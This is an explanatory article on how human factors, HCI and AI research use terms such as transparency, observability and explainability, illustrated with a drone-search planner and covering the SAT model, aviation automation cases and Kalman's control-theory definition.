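# Transparency, observability, understandability and explainability: what the terms mean in human factors, human-computer interaction and AI

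## The fields, the words and the situation they describe

Researchers use the terms transparency, observability, understandability and explainability to describe how well a person can know what an automated system is doing and why. Visibility, intelligibility, comprehensibility and interpretability are related terms. The terms come from several disciplines, and some authors use them interchangeably while others distinguish between them. This disagreement matters in practice because an engineer whose contract requires a "transparent" system needs to know whether it is enough to show a list of the system's inputs on a screen, or whether the people at the screen must also understand those inputs.

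All these terms describe the same situation. A system's internal workings turn inputs into an output, such as a recommendation or a warning. Some information about this process reaches a person through an interface. ACM's *HCI*, a 2013 curriculum guide from the Association for Computing Machinery, defines interfaces broadly enough to include hardware as well as software. The person then has to decide whether to rely on the output, and more reliance is not always better. In 2019 the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, organised a panel called *Explainable AI, System Transparency, and Human Machine Teaming*. The panel's introduction set the goal as appropriate trust, which includes recognising when not to trust the software.

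### Three fields and the people they have in mind

Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the study of how people interact with the other elements of a system. This is roughly the International Ergonomics Association's definition, which the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society has adopted and reprints in *Other Definitions of Human Factors and Ergonomics*. Much of the field grew out of wartime aviation, and the people it studies are still typically trained operators, such as pilots, plant controllers or soldiers supervising unmanned vehicles. They rarely choose their equipment, can't simply stop using it, and may have only seconds to act. The field's usual term is agent transparency, roughly the quality of a display that lets an operator grasp what an automated agent is doing and why.

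Human-computer interaction (HCI) overlaps with human factors but has its own conferences and habits. The University of Glasgow's *What's HCI?* quotes a 1992 definition that covers the "design, evaluation and implementation of interactive computer systems for human use" and the study of what happens around such systems. Compared with human factors, HCI more often deals with everyday users who have no special training and can frequently choose whether to use the software. HCI researchers tend to speak of intelligibility, a system's capacity to show its users what information it has and what it is doing with it.

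AI researchers build the systems. Much of the work in machine learning, where a program derives its behaviour from examples, assumes that the person trying to understand a model is its developer. The developer has the code, the training data and time to examine the model, and wants to find out whether it has learned to rely on irrelevant patterns. Interpretability and explainability are the main words in this field for making models understandable.

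These are tendencies, and AI researchers in particular have long worked on explanations for other audiences. William Clancey, one of the 2019 panellists, recalled that in the 1970s and 1980s explanation was an integral design principle for medical expert systems, programs that reasoned from human-written rules. More recently, the Explainable AI programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency, aimed to produce explanations for the users of learning systems as well as their builders.

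Still, the differences in audience have left a gap between the fields. Marc Steinberg of the Office of Naval Research told the National Academies panel that human factors researchers in high-reliability work bring expertise in safety and in how people perform when things go wrong, but that the use of AI in those settings has often been conservative. In his view, HCI researchers have explored inventive methods but considered too narrow a set of human issues for systems that make consequential decisions. Steinberg works on military systems, and an HCI researcher might well dispute his assessment of HCI. His account helps to explain why the vocabularies grew apart, since people who rarely build the same systems have had little need to agree on words.

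### A planner, six drones and an operator

Suppose one operator supervises six drones searching for a missing boat on a large lake. A planning program compares two ways of continuing the search. Plan A sends four drones straight across the open water. Plan B sends three drones around the sheltered shore, which takes longer. The program scores plan A 56 out of 100 and plan B 64, and recommends B. The scores come from a neural network trained on records of earlier missions. The operator has half a minute to accept B or choose A.

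Five things about this scene can vary, and most of the disputes over terms turn on which of them an author has in mind.

*Disclosure* is the information that the system makes available to the operator, whether or not the operator understands it. The screen could show only the letter B, or it could add the two scores, the wind forecast, the battery levels and an estimate of how often such scores turn out wrong. A system can disclose much more without helping the operator. For example, a screen that scrolled through the network's two million numerical weights would disclose the entire mechanism, but the operator would be no better able to choose.

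An *inspectable model* is one whose workings a person can follow without a second model to explain them. A network with two million weights is not inspectable, but the same two scores could have come from a short sum that anyone can check. The sum starts at 100, subtracts 2 points for each minute of flight, and subtracts 10 for each drone that must cross strong wind. If plan A takes 12 minutes and puts two of its drones in strong wind, it scores 100 − 24 − 20 = 56. If plan B takes 18 minutes and avoids the wind, it scores 100 − 36 = 64. It is also easy to see what would reverse the advice. If the wind dropped for one of plan A's drones, plan A would score 66 and beat plan B. A computer could have fitted those penalties to the mission records, so a learned model can be inspectable too. Engineers often call inspectable models white-box and the others black-box. Even with an inspectable model,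 if the screen shows only the letter B, the developer can follow the scoring but the operator cannot.

The developers might add a *post hoc explanation* to the network, which is an account of the output that a separate method produces after the model is built. A second program examines the network's scores and prints "plan B avoids strong wind". The network itself has not changed and is no easier to inspect.

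The line about wind may or may not be faithful. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what caused the output. The network might have scored plan B higher because B uses fewer drones and large missions happened to go badly in the training records. In that case, the line would describe the weather correctly but give the wrong reason for the scores. An engineer could test the explanation by setting the wind input to calm and changing nothing else. If the scores stay at 64 and 56, wind did not produce the gap. The operator has only half a minute and a plausible sentence, and cannot run this test.

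The last term is *comprehension*, which means that the operator has a correct enough picture of the planner to answer questions about it or to predict it. An operator who believes the unfaithful line will wrongly expect plan A to win on a calm day. An operator who has watched the planner for a year may predict its choices well even from a screen that shows only one letter. Comprehension belongs to the person, and no property of the screen guarantees it. Robert Hoffman, a psychologist on the 2019 panel, reported that many researchers in explainable AI had at first assumed otherwise, thinking that certain statements were explanations in themselves and that a user would receive, understand and act on them appropriately.

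Comprehending the *planner* differs from comprehending the *plan*, and the distinction affects how much an operator needs to know. The introduction to the National Academies panel describes successful systems with opaque algorithms, in which the display gives users enough context to judge a proposed solution themselves. The drone operator could look at a map of both routes, with flight times and wind, and conclude that plan B is sound without knowing why the planner recommended it. So an operator can sometimes have good reasons to rely on advice with little comprehension of its source. This works less well when the merits of a plan depend on things the operator cannot see or has no time to check.

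Whether the planner counts as well explained also depends partly on who is asking and when. The panel's organisers listed four occasions for explanation: while developers debug a system, while users train on it, while a user faces a particular decision, and after something has gone wrong. The two million weights that are useless to the operator during the search may be just what an investigator wants a month later.

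### Mental models and situation awareness

Comprehension has a slow part and a fast part, and psychologists have separate names for them.

A *mental model* is a person's lasting picture of how a system works in general. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, reviewed the term across several fields and found surprisingly few explicit definitions. Researchers in manual control, who study people steering or monitoring machines, assumed a mental model and used it to calculate how well a person should perform. Cognitive scientists wanted to know how people actually understand things, and one of them, Donald Norman, described that understanding as messy and incomplete. Rouse and Morris found more agreement about what mental models are for, so they defined a mental model as whatever enables a person to describe a system's purpose and form, explain its functioning and present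 state, and predict its future states. For the drone operator, this means knowing that the planner ranks search plans, that it penalises wind and flight time, and that it will probably switch to plan A if the wind falls.

Rouse and Morris admit that the definition does not fully separate a mental model from knowledge in general. If the two are the same, research on mental models risks discovering only that people need to know something to do their jobs. Mental models also cannot be observed directly. Rouse and Morris describe an experiment by Kessel and Wickens (1982), in which some people learned a control task by steering and others by watching an automatic controller. When both groups later had to monitor the system, those who had steered did clearly better, even though they no longer had the feel of the control stick to guide them. Kessel and Wickens inferred that the two groups had formed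 different mental models. The inference is reasonable, but they measured performance rather than the models themselves. Any claim that an interface has improved a user's understanding also rests on performance, so it is only as good as the questions or task chosen to test it. The experiment also shows that training can change how well people follow a system even when the system stays the same.

*Situation awareness* is a person's current grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley, also on the 2019 panel, divides it into three levels. In perception, the operator notices that the fourth drone's battery reads 30 per cent. In comprehension, the operator realises that this is too little for the crossing in plan A. In projection, the operator foresees that the drone will have to turn back in six minutes. Endsley's middle level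 concerns the meaning of the present moment, so it is narrower than comprehension of the planner as defined above. The planner is also part of the situation, and the operator may or may not be aware of which data it is using and what it is about to do.

A good mental model does not ensure good situation awareness. An operator may know exactly how the planner treats wind and still fail to notice that the wind sensor froze ten minutes ago. Conversely, an operator with a clear display may know every current value and next step but be unable to say how the planner would behave in tomorrow's weather. Hoffman remarks that most machine-generated explanations are local ("Why did it decide that?") rather than global ("How does it work?"). A correct answer about plan B may therefore add little to the operator's general understanding of the planner unless it is combined with many others.

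The two are connected, however, because a person with a sound mental model makes better sense of what the screen shows. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) offers the opinion that when time is short, explanations mainly improve mental models, which support situation awareness later, while the decision at hand depends on what the display shows in real time. The report also predicts that learning systems will strain mental models. If the developers retrain the planner overnight on new missions, a mental model that was accurate yesterday may be wrong this morning, even if the screen looks the same.

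### When two words name one property

Psychologists have long-standing names for two ways vocabulary can mislead. People commit the *jangle fallacy* when they use different words for the same thing and assume the things differ, and the *jingle fallacy* when they use one word for different things and assume the things are the same. Schönbrodt (2025) quotes a 1927 description of the jangle fallacy in the lecture notes *Theory crisis*. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, a recent paper on psychology's constructs, says the two fallacies make findings hard to compare across studies and subfields.

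One engineer might call the drone planner's display observable while another calls it transparent, using different words for the same property: the display shows the planner's current state and next step. A third engineer, a software developer, might also call the planner transparent, but mean that its scores come from a sum short enough to do by hand. "Transparent" would then refer to two separate properties, and a planner could have either without the other.

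This suggests a test for whether two words name the same property. If there is even one possible case where one word applies and the other doesn't, they name different properties.

The word "possible" matters because two properties can always occur together and still be different. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Properties* describes a world in which all the spheres, and nothing else, weigh exactly one gram. Even there, being a sphere is not the same as weighing a gram, because a heavier sphere could exist. Likewise, if every transparent system on the market were also explainable, that might show only that manufacturers sell the two features together.

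If the test separates two properties, they are different, but they may still be different if it fails to separate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on properties gives the example of being triangular and being trilateral. No figure can be one without being the other, yet one concerns angles and the other sides, and a person might believe that a shape has three sides without having considered its angles. Philosophers disagree about whether such pairs are one property or two, but the dispute matters less to someone designing a display. If no change to any system could raise its transparency without raising its explainability by the same amount, the designer would lose little by treating them as one.

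Relying on imagined cases to show that two things are separate can also mislead. We can easily imagine a gas at 300 kelvin whose molecules lack the matching average energy of motion, but the laws of physics rule it out, and many philosophers and scientists hold that temperature in a gas simply *is* that average energy. The stories above about unfaithful explanations and useless screens are imagined too. They show that the five things differ in meaning, and make it plausible that they vary independently in practice, but real systems and real users provide firmer evidence. Experiments can still be hard to interpret. If an experimenter discloses more and finds no gain in comprehension, the extra disclosure may not have helped, or the comprehension test may not have been sensitive enough to detect a small gain.

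People also easily mistake implication and causation for sameness, which is a stronger relation than either. One property can imply another without being identical to it, as being square implies being rectangular. The organisers of the 2019 panel asked their speakers whether transparency implies explainability. Even if it does, the two are the same only if explainability also implies transparency. Similarly, a fuller display may reliably improve operators' comprehension without being the same thing as that comprehension.

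All of this requires first knowing what an author means by a word, and the papers from that panel show how much care that takes. The introduction says that human factors researchers sometimes call transparency "observability" or "apparency", as though the three were names for one idea. A few pages later, Hoffman complains that the "interpretability" of an explanation means one thing in computational formalisms and something entirely different in psychology.

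## Transparency as a property of the operator's display

Human factors researchers usually treat transparency as a property of the interface, because operators can act only on information that reaches them in time to use it. Readable code does not help a pilot if nothing in the cockpit shows what the code is doing, nor does an accurate account of a failure that comes from an investigation months later. On this view, a designer should first decide what the operator will be able to see in time to intervene. The model's inner workings matter mainly because they affect what the display can show.

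### Silent compensation in the cockpit

Aviation accidents did much to shape this view. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, which the Royal Society published in 1990, Norman (1989) argued that the fault lay in automation that gave its operators too little feedback, and that critics were wrong to blame accidents on too much automation.

In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The imbalance would have swung the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to find the cause. The 747 rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

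Norman compares this with an imagined flight on which the captain hands the controls to the first officer. A first officer who had to correct more and more would probably have wondered aloud what was happening, whereas the autopilot made the same corrections silently. The crew would then have started looking for the fault while they could still deal with it. Norman also describes a 1979 crash on Cape Cod that did not involve automation. The captain became incapacitated during the approach, but his silence did not alarm the first officer because the captain rarely answered callouts anyway. Norman reasons that automation is not essential to the problem, since feedback can fail this badly between two people.

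Another of Norman's cases shows that a crew can miss information that is in plain view. An airliner was leaking fuel from one wing, and the autopilot kept it level by gradually turning the control wheel. All three crew members could have seen the wheel move, but none noticed until the flight engineer reported an odd fuel reading. Norman later took part in an informal re-run in a NASA simulator, and the flight engineer missed the wheel again, although he had read the report of the original incident. The wheel's movement was visible both times, so the feedback Norman calls for has to be information that people will actually notice.

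Norman wanted automation to give feedback more like the running conversation of a good crew, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it. More alarms would not meet that demand. He complained of instruments that each sound a buzzer at a fixed threshold, and of systems that comment so much that they become a "back-seat driver". A programmer could easily write a warning for a growing rudder correction or a falling fuel level, but the next fault would involve some other system. To catch it, the automation would have to monitor its own monitoring and detect that it was working harder than usual. Designers also had little reason to try, because an autopilot can do its job without giving the crew any feedback.

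### The SAT model

Norman does not say what the feedback should contain. In a 2004 paper on trust in automation, the human factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See based trust on three kinds of information, the "three Ps". *Purpose* concerns what the designers built the automation to do, and whether the operator is using it for that. *Process* concerns how it works and whether its method suits the task. *Performance* concerns how reliable and capable it is, and where it tends to fail. An operator needs all three, because a good record is a guide only to similar tasks. If the drone planner has done very well on lakes, an operator who knows only its record might trust it on a fast river, where the current carries the boat and the planner has not been used.

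In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) combined the three Ps with Endsley's levels of situation awareness to form the SAT model. The model defines agent transparency as a "descriptive quality of an interface", namely its ability to help the operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. An agent here is a robot or program that pursues goals with some independence. The model sorts the information the interface should show into three levels, which the table below applies to the drone planner.

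| SAT level | What the interface provides | On the drone operator's screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | The recommendation of plan B, its three routes on a map, and each drone's position and battery |
| 2 | The agent's reasoning, and the constraints it took into account | Strong wind over open water, flight times of 12 and 18 minutes, and the fourth drone's low battery |
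| 3 | Predicted outcomes, the likelihood of success, and the uncertainty of both | The expected finishing time, battery left on return, and the chance of finding the boat, with a warning that the forecast is two hours old |

Chen and colleagues discuss a similar case, a prototype called IMPACT in which one person supervises several unmanned vehicles. Much of their advice is about showing level 2 without a page of text. They describe a proposal to draw a vehicle's icon larger the sooner the vehicle can arrive, and to use the icon's opacity to show how well its equipment fits the task. An operator could then see at a glance why the agent had passed over the nearest vehicle. For level 3, they suggest colour-coding the reliability of each source behind a plan, so that an old weather report stands out.

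The SAT levels resemble Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection, but they are kinds of information, whereas Endsley's levels are states of a person's mind. Endsley's levels build on each other, since it is hard to foresee what a low battery will lead to without understanding what it means. An interface can show any SAT level without the others. Chen and colleagues give the example of an operator short of time, who may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. Our drone operator might see "Plan B: 18 minutes, batteries sufficient" and accept it, which can work because the planner has already made the projection. But the operator then depends more on the planner, because a screen without level 2 would not show that the projection relied on a frozen wind sensor.

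Level 2 is harder to supply than the table suggests. Chen and colleagues drew partly on a framework for agents organised around beliefs, desires and intentions. If a program stores its goals and constraints in that form, the interface can display them directly. The drone planner's neural network stores two million weights, so the reasons on the display would have to come from a post hoc explanation, which might be unfaithful. All three levels of the display could then be filled in while the operator had a false idea of why the planner preferred B. The SAT model specifies what kinds of reasons an interface should show, but it gives designers little help in checking that the displayed reasons are the real ones.

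The three levels list information to disclose, but the definition concerns whether the interface affords comprehension, which also depends on how the information is presented and who reads it. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise in the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, while the equivalent rise in odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks about fivefold. A trained operator may understand a screen of shaded icons that confuses a newcomer, so whether an interface is transparent under this definition depends partly on which operators the designer has in mind. One passage appears to equate transparency with the operator's "awareness and understanding" of the automation, which would make it a state of the person rather than a quality of the interface.

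### Trust that fits the machine

According to Chen and colleagues, the goal of transparency is calibrated trust, which is high for reliable automation and low for unreliable automation. They write that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency", because an operator who learns that a system is unreliable ought to trust it less.

They sort the operator's decisions with terms from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise. Accepting good advice is a hit and rejecting it is a miss. Accepting bad advice is a false alarm, and replacing it with something better is a correct rejection. Suppose the drone planner makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are good. An operator who sees only the letter of the recommended plan and accepts every one makes 80 good decisions. With a fuller display, the operator might accept 76 of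 the good recommendations and replace 15 of the bad ones with better plans. The operator would then accept 81 recommendations instead of 100, but make 91 good decisions instead of 80.

Higher trust ratings alone do not show that a display works. Researchers also need to know how reliable the automation was and whether operators relied on it at the right moments.

Human factors researchers later extended the model to cases where people and agents work more like colleagues. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the three levels as independent and adds "bidirectional" transparency, in which the agent also receives information about the person. In one example, an agent reports that its plan accounts for three constraints, and the operator, who has information the agent lacks, tells it to ignore one. Similarly, the drone operator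 might know from a passing ship that the wind has dropped. If the planner used the simple sum described earlier, removing the two wind penalties would raise plan A from 56 to 76, above plan B's 64. The operator could not have made that correction without seeing that wind was part of the reasoning. The example also widens the meaning of "transparency" to include the means to correct an agent as well as to follow it.

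### What a robot conveys about its human partner

Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force's research office had already proposed a broader account in *Being Transparent about Transparency* (2013). He objected that researchers had confined transparency to explanations of a robot's behaviour. His alternative has two halves, each made up of several "models", meaning bodies of information that the system should convey.

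*Robot-to-human* transparency covers what the system conveys about itself and its surroundings. An intentional model explains why the designers built the robot and how it will treat people, including when it might override an instruction. A task model gives its current goal, its progress and its mistakes. Lyons imagines a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. An operator who knows it is checking a victim for signs of life will leave it alone, whereas one who thinks it is flying back to base will suspect a fault. An analytical model describes how the robot makes decisions. An operator who knows that it combines satellite images with ground sensors can take over the navigation after learning that someone has tampered with the sensors. An environment model covers terrain, weather, threats and time limits, and how these affect what the robot can do.

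*Robot-of-human* transparency covers what the system conveys about its understanding of the person. A teamwork model shows who is responsible for which tasks and how much autonomy the robot currently has. A human state model concerns the person's workload, emotions and fatigue. If the drone planner detected that its operator was overloaded, it might report this and offer to route three of the drones itself. The system must convey this information to the person, so one that measured fatigue in secret would not be transparent in Lyons's sense.

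Lyons would build transparency into training as well as the interface, and in his account the system can supply information before, during or after an interaction. Training suits the intentional and analytical models best, because a robot's purpose and methods need a longer explanation than a busy screen allows. He also cautions researchers about experiments in which novices use a robot briefly, because people who understand it deeply could rely on it differently.

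Lyons and Havig (2014), in *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context*, define transparency as a method for establishing shared intent and shared awareness between a human and a machine. They warn that irrelevant or excessive information can leave people more uncertain than before. Their definition differs from that of Chen and colleagues, who treat transparency as a quality of the interface. If the drone operators took a good course on the planner, that would count as transparency in Lyons and Havig's sense, but the quality of the interface would not change.

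### Display transparency and explainability

In a statement for the 2019 National Academies panel, Endsley called transparency and explainability somewhat complementary and named three differences. Transparency works in real time, while the operator is still making decisions. It is generally a permanent part of the interface. It also covers more of what the operator needs, such as what the automation will do next and whether it can handle the conditions ahead. She traces explainability to programs that showed which rules they had followed to reach a conclusion, and finds that explanations still tend to be incomplete, vague, overly complex and too late for real-time use.

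The 2022 National Academies report keeps this division but uses the words differently. It divides system transparency into *display transparency*, which provides a real-time understanding of the system's actions, and *explainability*, which provides backward-looking information on the logic or reasoning behind its actions and recommendations. The difference could matter in a contract, because a supplier who promised "transparency" would owe the operator a good live display in Endsley's 2019 sense, but explanations as well in the report's sense.

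Separating the two is practical because an operator with half a minute can glance at a battery gauge but can't study an account of how the planner weighs every constraint. The committee therefore expects extensive explanations to come in quieter periods, such as a review after the mission.

Display transparency and explainability are harder to separate when an explanation arrives before the operator decides. The committee accepts that a system may explain a recommended course of action before anyone acts on it. It adds in a footnote that such an explanation still comes "after" a decision, even if the person receives it at the same time as the decision or earlier. That is true of the planner's decision, because the planner has finished scoring by the time "plan B avoids strong wind" appears on the screen. But the operator has yet to choose and will use the explanation to do so. In the SAT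 model, this kind of information belongs at level 2 of a live display, and Endsley's list of what operators need in real time includes *why* the automation is doing what it is doing. The same line of text can therefore belong to both display transparency and explainability.

Display transparency and explainability overlap, but they are different properties. A screen that shows each drone's position, battery level and next waypoint gives the operator a real-time picture without explaining any decision. If an investigator reconstructs the planner's reasoning a month after a failed search, the reconstruction explains a decision but comes too late to help anyone during the search. The two properties differ in when information reaches people and what they can do with it, so a designer cannot divide the work by giving all the reasons to one team and all the status information to another.

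### Miller's objection

People introduce automation largely because operators have too much to do. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that transparency makes no sense "as naively formulated", because in most circumstances an operator can't keep track of everything the automation is doing, and why, and still save mental effort. If the drone operator needed five seconds to take in one drone's state and reasons, six drones would take up the whole half-minute, and the automation would save little or no effort compared with planning the search by hand.

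Chen and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They expect workload to rise as an interface shows more information, and hope to limit the increase by using integrated graphics and having the agent calculate projections for the operator. The studies that the National Academies cite have conflicting results on whether operators feel a higher workload. Chen and colleagues also let designers leave out levels of the SAT model, so it is not quite the naive formulation that Miller attacks, but it gives only limited guidance on what to leave out on a given occasion.

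Miller proposes basing what the system reports on how the work was delegated, because a supervisor's instructions settle much of what a subordinate later needs to report. Miller and others had earlier developed Playbook, a system in which an operator calls up a ready-made manoeuvre, or "play", with a short command and can modify it. IMPACT, the project in which Chen and colleagues apply their three levels, also uses a Playbook system. If the drone operator calls for a search of the shore with three drones, the operator already knows the goal and roughly what each drone should be doing, so the screen can mainly show progress and departures from the plan.

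Miller has also argued that operators in demanding military settings will be too busy to review an AI system's performance as they work, so they should learn what they need beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings. The National Academies committee contrasts this proposal with Endsley's view that the live display matters more for systems that learn, because they strain operators' mental models. The committee calls for research to determine which information operators should get before, during and after their work, for each type of operation and degree of time pressure.

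Part of the dispute disappears once we separate information available in advance from information about events as they happen. A briefing can cover what the planner is for, how it treats wind and flight time, and what the developers changed last night. But no briefing could have warned the crew of the 747 that an engine would fail that day. Delegation has a similar weakness, because an operator who receives reports only of departures from the plan depends on the automation to detect them. The 747's autopilot kept the aircraft steady, as the crew had delegated it to do, until it no longer could. Miller's solution therefore needs automation that can detect when its own effort is abnormal, a problem Norman could not solve in general.

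Recent evidence supports Miller on the drawbacks of a fuller display. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) asked 24 US Army aviators to handle several computer tasks at once, with an automated aid that responded to estimates of their workload. The researchers varied whether the display showed the automation's state and rationale or was opaque, and whether the aviators could choose to hand over a task or the system forced the handover. Each aviator worked under all four combinations. The fuller display increased workload, and the aviators showed better comprehension and projection, Endsley's two higher levels, with the opaque display. Trust depended mainly on whether they could choose the handover. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, with more information on demand or in selected phases of a flight.

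That advice rests on a small group and a particular screen layout, and a better layout might have hurt the aviators' comprehension less. How the finding is described also depends on the definition of transparency. Vogl and colleagues call a display transparent because of what it contains, so they can report that transparency made comprehension worse. Chen and colleagues define an interface's transparency by how well it lets the operator understand the agent. By that definition, the fuller display would be the less transparent of the two if it worsened the aviators' understanding of the automation as well as of the tasks.

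## Observability in control theory, human-machine teamwork and software

The term "observability" came from control theory, the mathematics of regulating machines and processes. Some human factors researchers use it as another name for transparency, and software engineers later borrowed it too. In all three fields, it concerns learning what is happening inside a system from its outputs. The fields differ on who or what does the learning, and how soon.

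### Kalman's definition

Engineers often need to know a quantity that they can't measure directly. A system's *state* is the set of numbers that, together with its future inputs, determines what it will do next. Its *outputs* are its sensor readings. Rudolf Kalman, a Hungarian-American engineer, introduced observability around 1960 for systems described by linear equations. He defined a system as observable if its outputs over a period of time, along with any known inputs, are always enough to work out its state.

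Take one drone flying along a straight line at constant speed. Its state x consists of two numbers, position and velocity. Two equations describe it:

x′ = Ax

y = Cx

Here x′ is the state's rate of change, and y is the sensor reading. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and C describes which parts of the state the sensor measures. For this drone, A has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). The first row means that position changes at a rate equal to the velocity, and the second means that velocity does not change.

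To test for observability, an engineer stacks the rows of C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of quantities in the state. The system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning it contains n independent rows. The test works because the reading equals Cx, its rate of change equals CAx, the rate of change of that equals CA²x, and so on. Each row therefore gives an equation about the unknown state, and it takes n independent equations to find n unknowns. Rows beyond CAⁿ⁻¹ add no information because they are combinations of earlier rows.

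Suppose the sensor measures position, so that C = (1, 0). Then CA = (0, 1). The two rows are independent, so the rank is 2 and both parts of the state can be recovered. If the sensor reads 100 metres and then 130 metres two seconds later, the drone must be flying at 15 metres per second.

Suppose the sensor measures velocity, so that C = (0, 1). Then CA = (0, 0), so the rank is only 1. A reading of 15 metres per second fits a drone at the 100-metre mark and one at the 900-metre mark equally well, and later readings don't help because they are all the same. A navigator who knew the starting point could calculate the drone's position by adding the distance flown, but the sensor doesn't provide it.

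This definition doesn't involve a human, so a system can be observable even when nobody is looking at it. Control engineers do speak of an "observer", but they mean an algorithm that estimates the state from the readings.

The definition also assumes two things that people often lack. One is knowledge of A, whose human counterpart is a mental model. Someone with a wrong mental model can draw wrong conclusions from accurate readings. The other is enough time and precision. If each position reading could be off by a metre, two readings a tenth of a second apart could give a velocity that is wrong by 20 metres per second, while readings ten seconds apart would limit the error to 0.2, even though the rank is 2 in both cases.

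### Observability for a human partner

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) wanted designers to build in observability from the start, so that users can see what automated agents are doing, and will do next, "relative to the state of the process". On our drone operator's screen, an arrow showing a drone's heading would be of limited use without a map of the water already searched. They argued that many joint systems of people and automation work adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that communicate badly, although failures are usually blamed on human error.

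*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews experiments on transparency. According to its summary, this feedback should present events, meaning changes in the agent's state, so that operators can anticipate what comes next and quickly recognise abnormal patterns.

A battery reading of 30 per cent is a piece of data. A fall from 40 to 30 per cent in four minutes, when the plan allowed for five points, is an event. If the drone must keep 15 per cent in reserve, at this rate it will have to turn back in six minutes. If all the drones on the north side are losing charge too fast, the pattern suggests wind rather than one bad battery. Kalman's kind of observer could calculate all this from the raw numbers. An operator watching six changing percentages would have to remember the earlier values and do the arithmetic,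 so raw data that satisfy the first definition may fail the second.

Woods, a founder of this approach, calls machines that lack observability "strong silent automation". Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, use the term for machines that fail to give the signals people need to work with them. The autopilot that silently corrected for the 747's failing engine is an example. They also argue that making automation more capable doesn't remove the problem. Even when a machine has the right amount of freedom for its abilities, people can still be unable to observe or understand what it does.

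### Deciding what a partner needs to see

Christoffersen and Woods leave open which of the many changes inside a machine a display should show. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, propose a way to decide. They start from interdependence, the relationships that partners rely on to manage what they need from each other. These relationships are "hard" when one partner can't do a task without the other, and "soft" when the partner could manage alone but would do better with help, such as a warning or a message that a colleague is running late. They suggest that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they manage the soft kind.

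They derive three requirements from these relationships:

- *Observability* means making "pertinent aspects of one's status" observable to others, along with what one knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. It includes being able to notice and interpret the signals of others.
- *Predictability* means acting predictably enough that others can rely on one's actions when planning their own.
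- *Directability* means being able to direct others and to be directed by them.

The definition of observability itself uses the word "observable", so its meaning depends mostly on the word "pertinent". Johnson and colleagues count information as pertinent if one of the team's relationships depends on it. To find those relationships, a designer lists each task, the abilities it requires, who could perform it and who could help. The designer uses colours to rate how well each could perform or help. Yellow means that a performer is not fully reliable, or that a helper could make the performer more reliable.

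In our search, a drone's camera might pick out a white shape on the water. The drone is rated yellow because it sometimes mistakes waves for boats, and the operator is rated yellow as a helper because people may recognise boats better. From these ratings, the designer can work out that the drone must send the picture while it is still near the shape, and that the operator must be able to order another pass and know what the drone will do if no answer comes. Johnson and colleagues built on an earlier system by Terrence Fong, in which a robot asked its operator questions such as "Are these rocks?" and made its own decision if the answer came too late.

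The method partly addresses Miller's complaint that nobody can follow everything the automation is doing. If no task requires the operator to help with the drone's motor temperature, the display can leave it out until something goes wrong. Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, and aim for sufficient rather than maximum observability. But if the designer's list of tasks is incomplete, the display may leave out information the operator needs. For example, a designer who never imagined a frozen wind sensor would have no reason to show the age of the wind reading.

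The evidence for the method is limited. Johnson and colleagues illustrate it with their own entry in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, where 26 teams competed on three tasks, but a contest between whole systems can't show how much observability contributed. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that an earlier review of four models of transparency, including this one, found that attempts to validate them were largely incomplete or inconclusive.

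### Why directability is separate

Christoffersen and Woods asked for directability as well as observability, because an operator who can see a problem can't always fix it. Users should be able to redirect a machine fluently once they recognise a need to step in. An operator may see that the planner is using wind data from a frozen sensor but have no way to make it use other data. Another may have a working "change plan" button but too little information on the screen to know when to press it. Bradshaw and colleagues describe a machine that doesn't respond to human direction when something goes wrong as even more frustrating, or dangerous, than one that can't explain what it is doing.

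Control theory makes the same separation. Its counterpart to observability is controllability, which means that the inputs can bring a system to any desired state. If we give the drone on the straight line an engine, the first equation becomes x′ = Ax + Bu, where u is the acceleration the engine supplies. B is the column (0, 1), because the engine acts directly on velocity. The drone is controllable if the columns B and AB are independent. Here they are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the engine can bring the drone to any position and velocity, even if the only sensor measures velocity and the position is unobservable. If we remove the engine and fit a position sensor, the drone is observable but not controllable.

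Johnson and colleagues use the example of a guide dog to show how the need for direction arises. A blind person who relies on the dog to find the way has a new need to control where it goes. Automation can create the same need. An operator who delegates drone route planning to an automated planner, instead of planning each route by hand, needs some way to change the result.

Johnson and colleagues also reinterpret a 2007 field study by Kristen Stubbs, Pamela Hinds and David Wettergreen, in which scientists worked with a robot in a desert. The scientists couldn't watch the robot carry out their commands, which would have helped them sort out problems. They also didn't know why it made certain decisions, and they had no authority over some of its actions. Johnson's team treats these as failures of observability, predictability and directability respectively. The predictability label is debatable,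 because although knowing why a robot stopped may help someone predict when it will stop again, a person might also learn to predict the stops from experience.

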